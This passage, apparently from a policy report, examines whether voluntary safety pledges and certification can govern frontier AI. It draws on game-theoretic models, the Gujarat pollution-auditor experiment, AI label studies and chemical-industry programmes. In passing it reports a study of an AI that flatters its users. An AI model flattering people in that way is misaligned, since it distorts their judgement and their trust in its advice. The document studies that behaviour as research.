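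A company can also weaken the threat of a law by acting before talks begin. In Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, the company first acts alone, the regulator then tries to negotiate, and if that fails the regulator pushes for a law. The harder the regulator pushes, the more likely the law is to pass. If each unit of work in the example is worth 20 to society, a law is worth 100 after costs. A company that volunteers 3 units provides 51 of that, which leaves the regulator about half as much to gain from a law. If this lowers the chance of a law from 50 to 25 per cent, the most the company will accept in a deal falls from about 7 units to 5.6. Fleckinger and Glachant conclude that acting early leaves society worse off when a negotiated deal follows. It helps society if the regulator can only legislate, because the early work remains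 in place even if the bill fails.

Other models also give reasons for caution. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, finds that when companies lobby the legislature and deals aren't legally binding, a deal always falls short of what would be best for society, though it can do better than the law that would have passed. Hansen cannot rule out deals that raise companies' costs and leave society worse off, and suggests that giving the legislature a veto would reduce this risk.

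When a threat applies to a whole industry, free riding returns. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, give an example with two identical companies that will face a pollution tax unless they cut their combined emissions from 20 units to 16. If they share the cut, each earns 96. If one makes the whole cut, it earns 84 and the other earns 100. If neither cuts, the tax leaves each with 64. Each company therefore does best to make the whole cut if the other does nothing, and to do nothing if the other cuts. The target is still met, but one company makes the whole cut at a cost of 16, when sharing it would have cost the two companies 8 in total.

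This result is less reassuring for AI, because a tonne of pollution cut at one factory offsets a tonne emitted at another, while careful testing by one developer does not make a competitor's untested model safe.

### Pledges in an AI race

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, compare pledges with compulsory rules when developers race for a large prize. Two developers compete at a time. Working safely costs 1 per step, and working unsafely costs nothing and is 1.5 times as fast. Each step also brings in income of 4, which they split in proportion to their speed. The prize is 10,000 and takes 100 steps to reach at the safe speed. An unsafe winner suffers a disaster with probability r and loses everything. The average payoffs per step are:

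| Developer's choice | Against a safe competitor | Against an unsafe competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 152.4 × (1 − r) | 77 × (1 − r) |

At r = 0.6, two unsafe developers get about 31 each, while two safe ones get 51 each. But a developer facing a safe competitor gets 61 by being unsafe. This conflict between individual and group interests exists when r is between one-third and about 0.78. Below that range, the developers do better as a group by taking the risk, and above it, safe development prevails without intervention.

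Han and colleagues then let developers pledge to each other to work safely. The pledge takes effect only if both make it, and it may carry a small cost. The model has five strategies:

- Refuse to pledge and work unsafely.
- Refuse to pledge but work safely anyway.
- Pledge, then break the pledge.
- Pledge and work safely if the competitor pledges too, but otherwise work unsafely. Never punish a cheat.
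- Do the same, but punish a competitor that breaks its pledge.

Punishment slows both the cheat and the punisher. In a second version, an outside institution punishes the cheat. The simulated population has 100 developers, who tend to copy strategies that earn more and occasionally try another at random.

When the risk is low, most developers openly refuse to pledge and work unsafely. In the lower part of the conflict range, those that pledge and punish do best, and at higher risks most work safely without a pledge. The pledge works in the conflict range because it is conditional. Unless both developers pledge, both work unsafely, so one that refuses to pledge cannot exploit one that would have kept its word. A company that publicly promises to be safe whatever its competitors do lacks this protection.

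With no option to pledge, punishment falls on all unsafe work. If it slows the offender a lot and the punisher only a little, it also suppresses risk-taking when r is low, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. If it slows the punisher a lot, much unsafe work continues in the conflict range. Pledging improves both results, and a regulator doesn't need to know the level of risk in advance. Some cheats still survive when punishing slows the punisher a lot. In one such case, the punisher stops completely to reduce a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5.

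The "collective" in this model includes only the developers. When the chance of disaster is 30 per cent (r = 0.3), each developer earns about 54 per step from unsafe work and 51 from safe work, so that risk is acceptable under the model. Society would prefer safe work if the expected harm to everyone else exceeded 3 per developer per step. Some rules that count as over-regulation in the model might then be sensible.

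Han and colleagues also assume that developers or the institution can always see when someone breaks a pledge. A rough calculation with their figures, assuming that a cheat caught early earns almost nothing, gives the chance of detection needed to make cheating an honest partner unprofitable. It is about one in six at r = 0.6 and about 45 per cent at r = 0.4, where unsafe work is more profitable. A developer can skip a safety test without any outsider noticing, so such pledges would need outside audits as well as penalties.

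### A step towards law, or a way to delay it

In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written during the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Wildeford argues that pledges can develop into law. A few companies adopt a safety practice, governments and other companies take it up, and it becomes normal in the industry. Legislators can then require it, knowing that it works. Wildeford writes that this happened in aviation, where airlines adopted standards through their associations before regulators built on them.

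Courts could act sooner. In a negligence case, a court decides whether the company took reasonable care, often by looking at what similar companies do. If most developers ran a certain test before release, a developer that skipped it and caused harm would be harder to defend, even if it had never pledged anything. But if two days of testing is normal, a victim will struggle to show that two days was careless. Companies that expect courts to read their pledges also have a reason to keep them vague.

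Wildeford also gives the opposing case. Google dropped its 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and competition gives other companies a reason to abandon their pledges. Aviation had decades to turn good practice into law, while AI may become dangerous within a few years. Lawmakers often learn from disasters, as Pennsylvania did when it passed its first dam safety law after the Austin Dam collapsed in 1911 and killed 78 people. But an AI disaster could be too large to leave a second chance. Wildeford wants companies to keep making pledges but thinks binding rules will probably have to follow.

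Some experimental evidence supports the worry that pledges delay regulation. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, researchers told voters, activists and government officials about fairly modest environmental programmes run by companies. All three groups became less inclined to seek strict regulation, especially when every company in the industry had joined. A pledge that covers the whole industry may therefore be the best kind both for protecting the industry's reputation and for delaying a law.

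A company's response when legislators propose to make its own pledge compulsory is more informative than its original motives, because, as Potoski and Prakash point out, a programme that began as a way to avoid regulation can become serious later. If the company already keeps its pledge, the law should cost it little and would force careless competitors to catch up. Opposition would suggest that it values the pledge mainly as a substitute for law. The company may have reasonable objections to the rest of the bill, though, so its position on the clauses closest to its pledge is the best guide.

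The timing of pledges can also indicate why companies make them. Companies that pledge mainly to prevent a law will promise most when a bill looks likely to pass, and weaken their promises once it fails. If pledges are developing into a real standard, they should become more precise even when no bill is pending, and companies should face consequences for breaking them.

Legislators can also make delay less rewarding. They could pass a law with a fixed start date and suspend it only if outside auditors confirm by then that every developer has met a stated target. Companies could still act voluntarily, but a promise alone would no longer keep the law from taking effect.

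## Experiments: who pays the auditor, and how buyers use labels

A law that relies on outside auditors works only if they tell the truth, and theory gives reasons to doubt that they will when the company they audit chooses and pays them. This is hard to test by observing existing schemes, because companies that pick strict auditors probably differ in other ways from companies that pick lenient ones. A difference in their records could therefore come from either the auditor or the company. Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly assigning companies to different rules, so that the groups should be alike, on average, in everything except the rules.

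There are too few frontier developers for a trial that varies who pays the auditor, so the evidence on auditors comes from factories in India. Other researchers have tested how people respond to labels on AI systems, mostly with online volunteers.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat oversees about 20,000 industrial plants. In 1996 the state's High Court introduced private audits because the regulator's inspections seemed to be failing. Every plant with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor each year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's air and wastewater, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

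The rules were strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for a false report. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. A plant that filed no report risked closure.

Yet plants, auditors and the regulator all agreed that the reports were unreliable, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, which suggests that some auditors were selling reports without taking all the measurements.

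Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to try a different arrangement. Their sample was all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. A lottery put 233 plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the usual system. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the result.
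- A central fund, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. This covered a proper audit and left a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges measured a random fifth of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. Auditors knew that this could happen at any plant under the new rules.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

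### What happened to the reports and the pollution

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the engineers to some of the plants under the usual system, without telling the auditors. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 7 per cent of readings above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59 per cent above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings lay between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers'. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one in that range, because it lets the plant pass without looking suspiciously clean.

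The figures for all pollutants together, worked out from the paper's estimates, are:

| | Usual system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules removed about four-fifths of the false passes, but some auditors still skewed their results. Under the new rules, 39 per cent of the auditors' particle readings were just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the engineers' readings.

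In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new rules, so the change can't be explained only by the new rules attracting more honest firms. The auditors already knew how to do an honest audit, and did so more often once it no longer lost them business.

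About six months after the last audits, the researchers found that plants under the new rules polluted less on average than plants under the usual system, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in wastewater, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The result also depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the usual system. Capping the top one per cent of readings shrinks the improvement to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers give reasons for thinking those readings are genuine.

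The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the pollution cuts came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities more than 70 per cent of the time. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so less than 10 per cent of the time. Truthful audits seem to have changed plants' behaviour only where someone was ready to act on the results.

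Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the new rules at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They also note that roughly three plants in ten filed no audit report each year, under either system, despite the threat of closure. The researchers suspect that these included especially dirty plants, and no auditor could fix this problem. A careless company can avoid a voluntary scheme even more easily, since it risks no penalty for staying out.

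### Which parts of the new rules mattered

Random assignment, central payment and re-checks began at the same time in the same plants, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The sample was too small to test each one on its own.

Pay for accuracy is a partial exception because it began a year later. During 2009, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules fell, presumably because plants were cleaning up. When accuracy pay began at the start of 2010, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, while reports under the usual system stayed flat. This suggests that the bonus by itself made auditors more truthful. The evidence is weaker than for the main result, though, because the bonus began at the same time for all the plants under the new rules, and something else could have changed for them then.

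Re-checks may also have improved accuracy on their own. Auditors who had recently had a surprise re-check at a plant under the usual system then reported more accurately at other such plants. Comparing each firm with itself rules out the explanation that better-paid auditors became more careful in general, since that would also have improved their work under the usual system.

Duflo and colleagues doubt that the parts would do much on their own. Auditors who were paid more but not re-checked could keep the money and go on inventing numbers. If re-checks were the only change, plants could still shop for a lenient auditor, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. Auditors assigned at random but paid the old price could not afford to take the measurements. The trial is therefore good evidence for the whole package, but not for a scheme that uses only one part, such as a central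 fund that pays auditors whom the companies still choose.

### A simulated market for AI systems

Even honest certificates have no effect on a market if buyers ignore them. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) turned Akerlof's "lemons" model into an online game to test how people use information about quality.

The 330 participants each made thirty decisions, ten about whether a photograph showed skin cancer, ten about whether to approve a loan, and ten about whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, they could answer themselves or hand the question to one of ten simulated AI systems. A good system was right 90 per cent of the time and a bad one 15 per cent. Participants learned at once whether each answer was right and earned an extra 10 pence if it was. The game then replaced all ten systems, so nobody could find a good one and stay with it.

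The researchers varied how many of the ten systems were bad (three, six or nine) and whether participants saw only the systems' names or also an accuracy score, supposedly from earlier tests. Participants were not told how many systems were bad. All the good systems and a third of the bad ones scored about 90 per cent, while the other bad systems scored about 65 per cent. A low score therefore always meant a bad system, but a high score did not guarantee a good one. Fifty people played each of these six versions. Another thirty played a version with nine bad systems in which a second score, for the quality of the training data, showed exactly which system was good.

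The researchers expected people to get about 55 per cent of the answers right on their own. The figures in the second and third columns below follow from the experiment's design and can be compared with that estimate.

| Bad systems in ten | Chance that a random system is right | Chance that a high-scoring system is right | Decisions handed to AI, with and without scores combined | Extra correct answers in ten with scores |
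|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 60% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 33% | 0.3 (could be chance) |

With six bad systems in the market, participants should have used AI only when they could see the accuracy score. Without the score, they did better alone than with AI (55 per cent against 45), but the score raised the figure for AI to 65 per cent. Yet it had no clear effect on how often people used AI, in this market or the other two. It helped because those who did use AI chose better systems. The researchers estimate that the score made up for almost two-thirds of the earnings people lost when the number of bad systems doubled from three to six.

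If buyers of real AI systems behave similarly, a certificate would mostly move customers from uncertified developers to certified ones and bring few new customers to the industry. Developers would still have a reason to get certified, though uncertified developers would also have a reason to resist the scheme.

Participants overestimated how common bad systems were in the market as a whole when there were three, and underestimated it when there were six or nine. Thirty rounds of feedback barely corrected this. With nine bad systems, participants still handed a third of their decisions to a system, although a randomly chosen one was wrong more than three-quarters of the time.

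Complete information solved only part of the problem. The thirty people who could identify the good system with certainty used AI for 58 per cent of their decisions, and each got about five fewer answers right than if they had used it every time. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI as reasons, but did not test them.

The game is closer to a real purchase than a questionnaire is, because a bad choice cost participants money, though only pence. But it leaves out much of what a certifier would need to know. All the systems cost the same, so the results don't show how much more anyone would pay for a better score. The scores were also free to produce, and participants knew how often a bad system would get a high score, which buyers of frontier AI don't know.

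### Labels that people say they trust

Most other studies of AI labels ask people what they would do, and the answers are usually encouraging.

In an early study, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed another 302, chosen to match the census. They used an existing Swiss certificate, the Digital Trust Label, which is based on an outside audit against 35 criteria for security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. Participants imagined AI systems with and without the label in three high-stakes cases (medical diagnosis, a loan and a job application) and three low-stakes ones (music recommendations, route planning and price comparison). The label raised their trust and their stated willingness to use the AI in both kinds of case, and more so when the stakes were high.

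The interviews suggest that a label reassured people more about privacy than about whether the AI would do its job well. The interviewees strongly preferred independent audits. They also saw that a criterion such as "fairness" could mean different things to different people.

Not everyone may prefer independent certification. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) found mixed views among interviewees on whether developers should certify themselves or leave it to a third party. One interviewee wanted a central body so that not just anyone could invent a label, while another thought the users of the labels should do the certifying, "quite democratically".

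de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, report three experiments in which a label again raised trust and the stated intention to use an AI system. The label worked better when it listed the principles behind it than when it merely called the system trustworthy. The mechanism was mainly what psychologists call cognitive trust, a judgement that the system is competent and reliable, and had less to do with warm feelings towards it. The first experiment was small, with 128 people whom the researchers reached through social media and direct messages, most of them in Germany.

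In their third experiment, people who had seen a labelled system trusted an unlabelled one less and were less inclined to use it, although the missing label was their only evidence against it. This fits the theory, in which buyers will pay less for anything uncertified once a certificate is established.

### When the label meets a decision

The evidence is less clear when researchers ask people for a decision instead of an opinion. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which about 71 per cent of investors who had used an automated financial adviser called certification very important. In the paper's own experiment, 520 people imagined inheriting €100,000 and decided how much of it to let an adviser invest. One group got an AI adviser with no information about its quality. A second was told that TÜV, a German certifier well known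 for its car inspections, had certified the AI. A third was told that a mathematical proof guaranteed the AI would respect their wishes about risk. A fourth got a human adviser with a certificate.

| Adviser | Average investment | Trust, on a scale of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no information | €51,700 | 3.16 |
| AI, certified | €54,500 | 3.06 |
| AI, mathematically proven | €56,000 | 3.04 |
| Human, certified | €59,700 | 3.27 |

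The differences between the three AI advisers could all be chance. People felt they understood the proven AI better than the one without any information, but they did not trust it more. Results mattered far more to them, and their trust changed substantially when the researchers told them, five imaginary years later, that the investment had made or lost money.

Certificates may still affect investors, since a study of this size could miss a modest effect and the money was imaginary. The description of the certified AI may also have weakened the label by warning that certification "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". An honest certificate for a frontier model would probably need a similar warning.

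Tausch and colleagues also report that a 2024 study by Wischnewski and others found no effect of AI certification labels. The suggested explanation was that a label helps a system people initially doubt, but adds nothing once their trust passes a tipping point. If so, a famous AI developer would gain less from a certificate than an unknown one. Lerner and Tirole raised a similar worry about well-known companies in their model.

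Labels can also change people's opinions without much changing their behaviour. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people used or rated an AI that flatters its users, with either no label or one of three warnings. A plain notice that the system was an AI made no detectable difference. Warnings about the flattery slightly lowered people's trust in the system and their wish to return to it, by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, but had only a limited effect on how far its advice swayed them. The study tested warnings, not certificates, but its results are a reason not to assume that a change in stated trust means a change in behaviour.

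A label's wording can shift impressions without any audit behind it. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, had 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The wording did not significantly change how they judged specific situations on the road, but those who read "trustworthy" thought the technology was easier to use and credited it with more goodwill.

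Buyers may also read more into a certificate than the certifier meant. Tausch and colleagues describe a 1999 study of WebTrust, a seal certifying an online shop's business and security practices. Shoppers took it as a sign that the products were good. Similarly, if a certificate confirmed that a developer had run its safety tests, customers could easily take it as a guarantee that the model was safe, and the developer would have little reason to correct them.

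### From factories and volunteers to frontier AI

The Gujarat rules relied on a second measurement. An engineer could return to the same chimney or drain ten days later and use the same method, and the accuracy bonus was calculated from the difference between the two readings. Part of an AI audit could work this way. If a developer reports how often a model broke into a practice network and keeps an unchanged copy of the model, a second team can repeat the test. A red-team exercise is much harder to re-check because two honest teams with different skills may get different results, and a bonus for agreement might just lead them to copy each other.

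Some safety properties can't be checked by comparing single readings. Cihon and colleagues class safety against rare or varied threats as a "credence attribute", a quality that outsiders can recognise only from a trend across many observations. A certifier can gather those observations more easily than a customer can, but a second certifier would have to gather them all again to check the first.

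Random assignment would also be harder for frontier AI than it was in Gujarat, which had dozens of audit firms that could do roughly the same job at any textile plant. An auditor of frontier AI may need months to learn how one company works, and few auditors are qualified. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may work better where an auditor must first invest in understanding a client, as in financial auditing.

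The label studies have a different weakness because they tested members of the public. A bank that buys access to a frontier model has lawyers, security staff and perhaps a rule about which certificates its suppliers must hold. It might respond to a certificate much more strongly than a volunteer who sees a logo for a few seconds, or it might ignore the logo, ask for the full audit report and run its own tests. Experiments with consumers cannot show which is more likely.

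None of the experiments deals with rare catastrophes, which give buyers too little feedback to learn which certificate to believe. The bad systems in the AI market were wrong 85 per cent of the time, and participants found out immediately. If a system instead worked perfectly except for one disastrous failure in every 10,000 uses, and all 330 participants used it for all thirty of their decisions, there would be more than a one in three chance that nobody saw it fail.

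The AI studies also put all the consequences on the person choosing, whereas much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on others. In Gujarat, others were affected, because factories pollute their neighbours' air and water. But the pressure on the dirtiest plants there came from a regulator that could cut off their electricity, not from their customers.

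## Statistical studies of voluntary programmes in other industries

Factories in Gujarat were assigned to the new audit rules by lottery. Companies choose whether to join a voluntary programme, which makes its effects hard to measure. If the members of a chemical safety programme pollute less than other companies, the programme may have made them cleaner, or cleaner companies may have been more likely to join.

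Economists call this problem self-selection. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger explain in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that it can mislead in either direction. A programme looks better than it is if it attracts companies that would have cut their pollution anyway, and worse if it attracts companies that find pollution hard to cut and join to learn from the others.

### How researchers allow for self-selection

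One approach, difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. Suppose member plants emit 100 tonnes a year on average before a programme begins and 80 afterwards, while other plants go from 60 to 45. The members still emit more, but they also did before the programme. They cut 20 tonnes and the others cut 15, so the method attributes the extra 5 to the programme. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the programme. The result can depend on whether researchers measure that change in tonnes or as a percentage. In this example, the members cut emissions by 20 per cent and the others by 25 per cent, so in percentage terms the programme seems to have made its members' cuts smaller.

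A fixed-effects model gives each plant its own baseline, so lasting differences between plants cancel out. But the estimate of the programme's effect then depends only on plants that join or leave during the study, which may be few.

Researchers can also look for an "instrument", something that pushes a company to join but doesn't directly affect the plant they are studying. In Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's example, political pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, which would also bring in a Louisiana plant that faced no such pressure. If plants like the one in Louisiana then become cleaner, the programme is probably the reason. The method fails if Dow's engineers learn something in New Jersey that makes it cheaper to clean up in Louisiana.

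In matching, a simpler method, researchers compare each programme member with non-members that resemble it in size, industry and other recorded characteristics. They cannot match on unrecorded characteristics, such as how much a plant's manager cares about safety.

All these methods need data on companies that stayed out of the programme, and such companies have little reason to volunteer any. But since 1987, US law has required manufacturing plants above a certain size to report their releases of listed chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which publishes the data in the Toxics Release Inventory. Most of the best studies of voluntary programmes use this inventory.

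### Responsible Care without outside checks

The American chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. During the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30 to 14 per cent. The association made the programme a condition of membership.

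King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* describes the six codes of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme. The codes contained over 100 management practices but set no levels for emissions. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The Chemical Manufacturers Association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled any, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

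*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes a test of the programme that campaigners ran in 1992. They called 192 member plants and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required members to make public. Only 58 per cent responded, and 17 per cent of those, or about 19 plants, answered every question.

King and Lenox examined 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's releases by toxicity and compared the total with the amount expected for a plant of its size and industry. To identify companies with a public reputation to protect, they asked business students which ones they recognised. Large and well-known companies were more likely to be members of the programme, and so were companies that polluted more than expected for their size and industry.

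Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant in a fixed-effects model, but that model had little change in membership to draw on, since the number of member companies grew only from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996. King and Lenox conclude that the programme probably did not speed up its members' progress, and are more cautious about whether it slowed it.

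The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in this period. After 1990, non-members cut their emissions faster than before, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it and so affected them more than its members. If so, comparing members with non-members would miss the programme's main benefit, or even make the programme look like a failure.

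Gamper-Rabindran and Finger question some of King and Lenox's data. King and Lenox estimated the size of plants in earlier years partly from plants' own reports of how their output had changed since the previous year. A plant whose output had fallen by 20 per cent might report this as 0.8, 8 or 80.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used instrumental variables and data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase offset between three and four years of progress. An earlier draft, which covered fewer plants, found no average effect in most versions of the analysis and an increase of 7 to 9 per cent in a few. It is therefore more certain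 that membership did not reduce pollution than that it raised it by any particular amount.

King and Lenox argue that a promise to pollute less could lead to more pollution because membership works as a kind of insurance. It makes companies look alike from outside, so a dirty one attracts less pressure, and after an accident a member can point to the programme as evidence that it took care. Regulators may also be less strict with members. *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018) found that members received fewer planned inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones, although their overall chance of an inspection was no lower.

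Responsible Care did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years, again using instrumental variables. They estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69 per cent. When they used matching instead, the estimate was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would still save $180 million a year.

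These figures are rough. Accidents that involved industrial processes or breaches of the programme's codes fell by an estimated 5.75 per 100 plants. That is more than the estimated fall in all accidents, although the total presumably includes these accidents.

The same programme may have reduced accidents and not pollution because companies suffer much more of the harm from accidents than from pollution. An explosion injures a company's own workers and stops its production, while its neighbours breathe most of the pollution. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that plants follow safety requirements out of self-interest. But they found no significant effect of membership on accidents between 1995 and 2010, so the benefit may have been limited to the early years, or other companies may have caught up.

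### What changed when auditors arrived

In 2002 the association announced that every member would need a certificate from an independent auditor. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that by then government rules covered 75 per cent of Responsible Care's original requirements for members, up from 13 per cent in 1988. Certification began in 2005, and all members had to complete their audits by the end of 2007 and renew the certificate every three years.

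The companies were already members when the association imposed the audits, so researchers could test the effect of the audits by comparing members with other chemical companies before and after 2005.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and detected no effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 plants over the same period and found no significant effect on how often accidents happened or how serious they were.

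The most likely reason is that the audits did not require any specific level of emissions. Auditors visited headquarters and plants to confirm that the company had a system for setting environmental and safety goals, assessing its progress and correcting problems. A company with an excellent system could therefore pass even if its goals were undemanding.

The studies could also have missed a real effect. Members knew from 2002 that auditors were coming, and any improvements they made in the next two years would count as part of the "before" period. Accidents are also so rare that modest effects are hard to detect. At a rate of 4 accidents per 100 plants a year, 300 plants would have 12. A fall of one-fifth would mean two or three fewer, and the number could easily vary by that much by chance.

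In their 2014 draft, Li and colleagues suggested a more hopeful explanation, that certification helps where a programme is failing, as Responsible Care was on pollution, and adds little where the programme already works, as Responsible Care did on accidents. But for the pollution half they relied on an unfinished study, whose published version found no improvement in pollution from certification.

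### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the EPA asked the heads of thousands of companies to reduce their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. The national goal was to cut releases from 1988 levels by 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995. About 1,300 companies agreed, and according to the EPA the country reached the 50 per cent target a year early.

Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, describe how little the EPA's programme demanded. Companies did not have to set their own targets, and the EPA did not penalise those that stayed out or dropped out. Participants got publicity, technical information and certificates of appreciation. A company counted as a participant even if only one of its plants took part. Because the baseline was 1988, three years of reductions from before the programme also counted towards its goal.

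The EPA's success is therefore weak evidence that the programme caused the reductions, and researchers have disagreed for years about whether it did. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied chemical companies from 1991 to 1993 and found, after correcting for self-selection, that participation significantly reduced releases. Participation also lowered companies' current return on investment but raised their expected long-run profits, which would help to explain why companies took part even though there was no penalty for refusing.

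*Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2007) covered 19 industry groups up to 1995 and attributed the decline in releases to a trend independent of the programme. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions* (Innes and Sam, 2008) summarises the dispute, saying that the programme's effect disappears once the analysis allows for changes over time that affect all companies. If new technology and stricter laws are cutting every company's releases by 10 per cent a year, an analysis that leaves out this trend can credit the programme with part of the fall.

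Later researchers had records of which individual plants had made a commitment, but they still reached different conclusions. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) studied 2,034 plants owned by companies that had joined the programme and found that plants that had made their own commitment did no better than those that had not. Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, found that participating plants cut their releases significantly faster than non-participants.

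The two studies used different comparison groups. Bi and Khanna included plants whose parent companies had never joined. Vidovic and Khanna excluded them to test whether plants would cut pollution without any reward of their own, since a company got its good publicity whichever of its plants took part. But a company that had promised to cut its releases might have pressed all its plants to do so, including those that made no commitment. Both groups in Vidovic and Khanna's study would then have improved, and the comparison would not show the effect. Bi and Khanna's comparison avoids this problem but has the original one, because companies that refused the EPA's invitation may have differed from those that accepted.

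### ISO 14001

Certification under ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, usually involves an outside audit, though a company may declare its own compliance. Like the later version of Responsible Care, the standard sets no limits on emissions.

The best-known favourable result comes from Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with weak swords*. They studied over 3,000 American facilities regulated as major sources of air pollution, and found that certified ones reduced their emissions more than the others. In a companion study of about 3,700 facilities, they found that certified ones also complied better with the law, after allowing for their past records and their decision to join. They suggest that the standard's audits discourage managers from breaking rules on purpose, and that its management system helps those who did not know the rules or had lost track of them.

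They also interviewed three managers at certified plants, and only one thought consumers learned anything from the certificate. All nine government regulators they interviewed knew ISO 14001 and took it as a sign of some commitment, and one official called it the "gold standard" for programmes of its kind. Some certified companies were suppliers to Ford, which required certification. The standard seems to have spread largely because regulators and corporate customers recognised it, and only a little because consumers did.

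Other studies found smaller effects or none. In *ISO 14001 Certification and Environmental Performance in Quebec's Pulp and Paper Industry*, Barla used monthly data from 37 plants between 1997 and 2003. Certification did not reduce the solids in their wastewater or the amount of water they discharged. It did reduce the oxygen that the waste uses up as it decays, but only in the first year after certification. A plant may well make a special effort around its first audit and then relax, which a study covering only that year would miss.

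*ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, by Nemati, Zheng and Hu, studied American makers of transport equipment. Certification reduced on-site pollution only at the tenth of plants that released the most, and it did not reduce the pollution that plants sent elsewhere. The pollution cuts in Gujarat also came from the dirtiest plants, so a scheme's average effect across all members can understate its effect where the problem is worst.

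Some early studies reported large benefits but deserve little weight. They used questionnaires, and the managers who judged the results were probably the ones who had decided to get certified, as Vidovic and colleagues point out in their 2013 draft.

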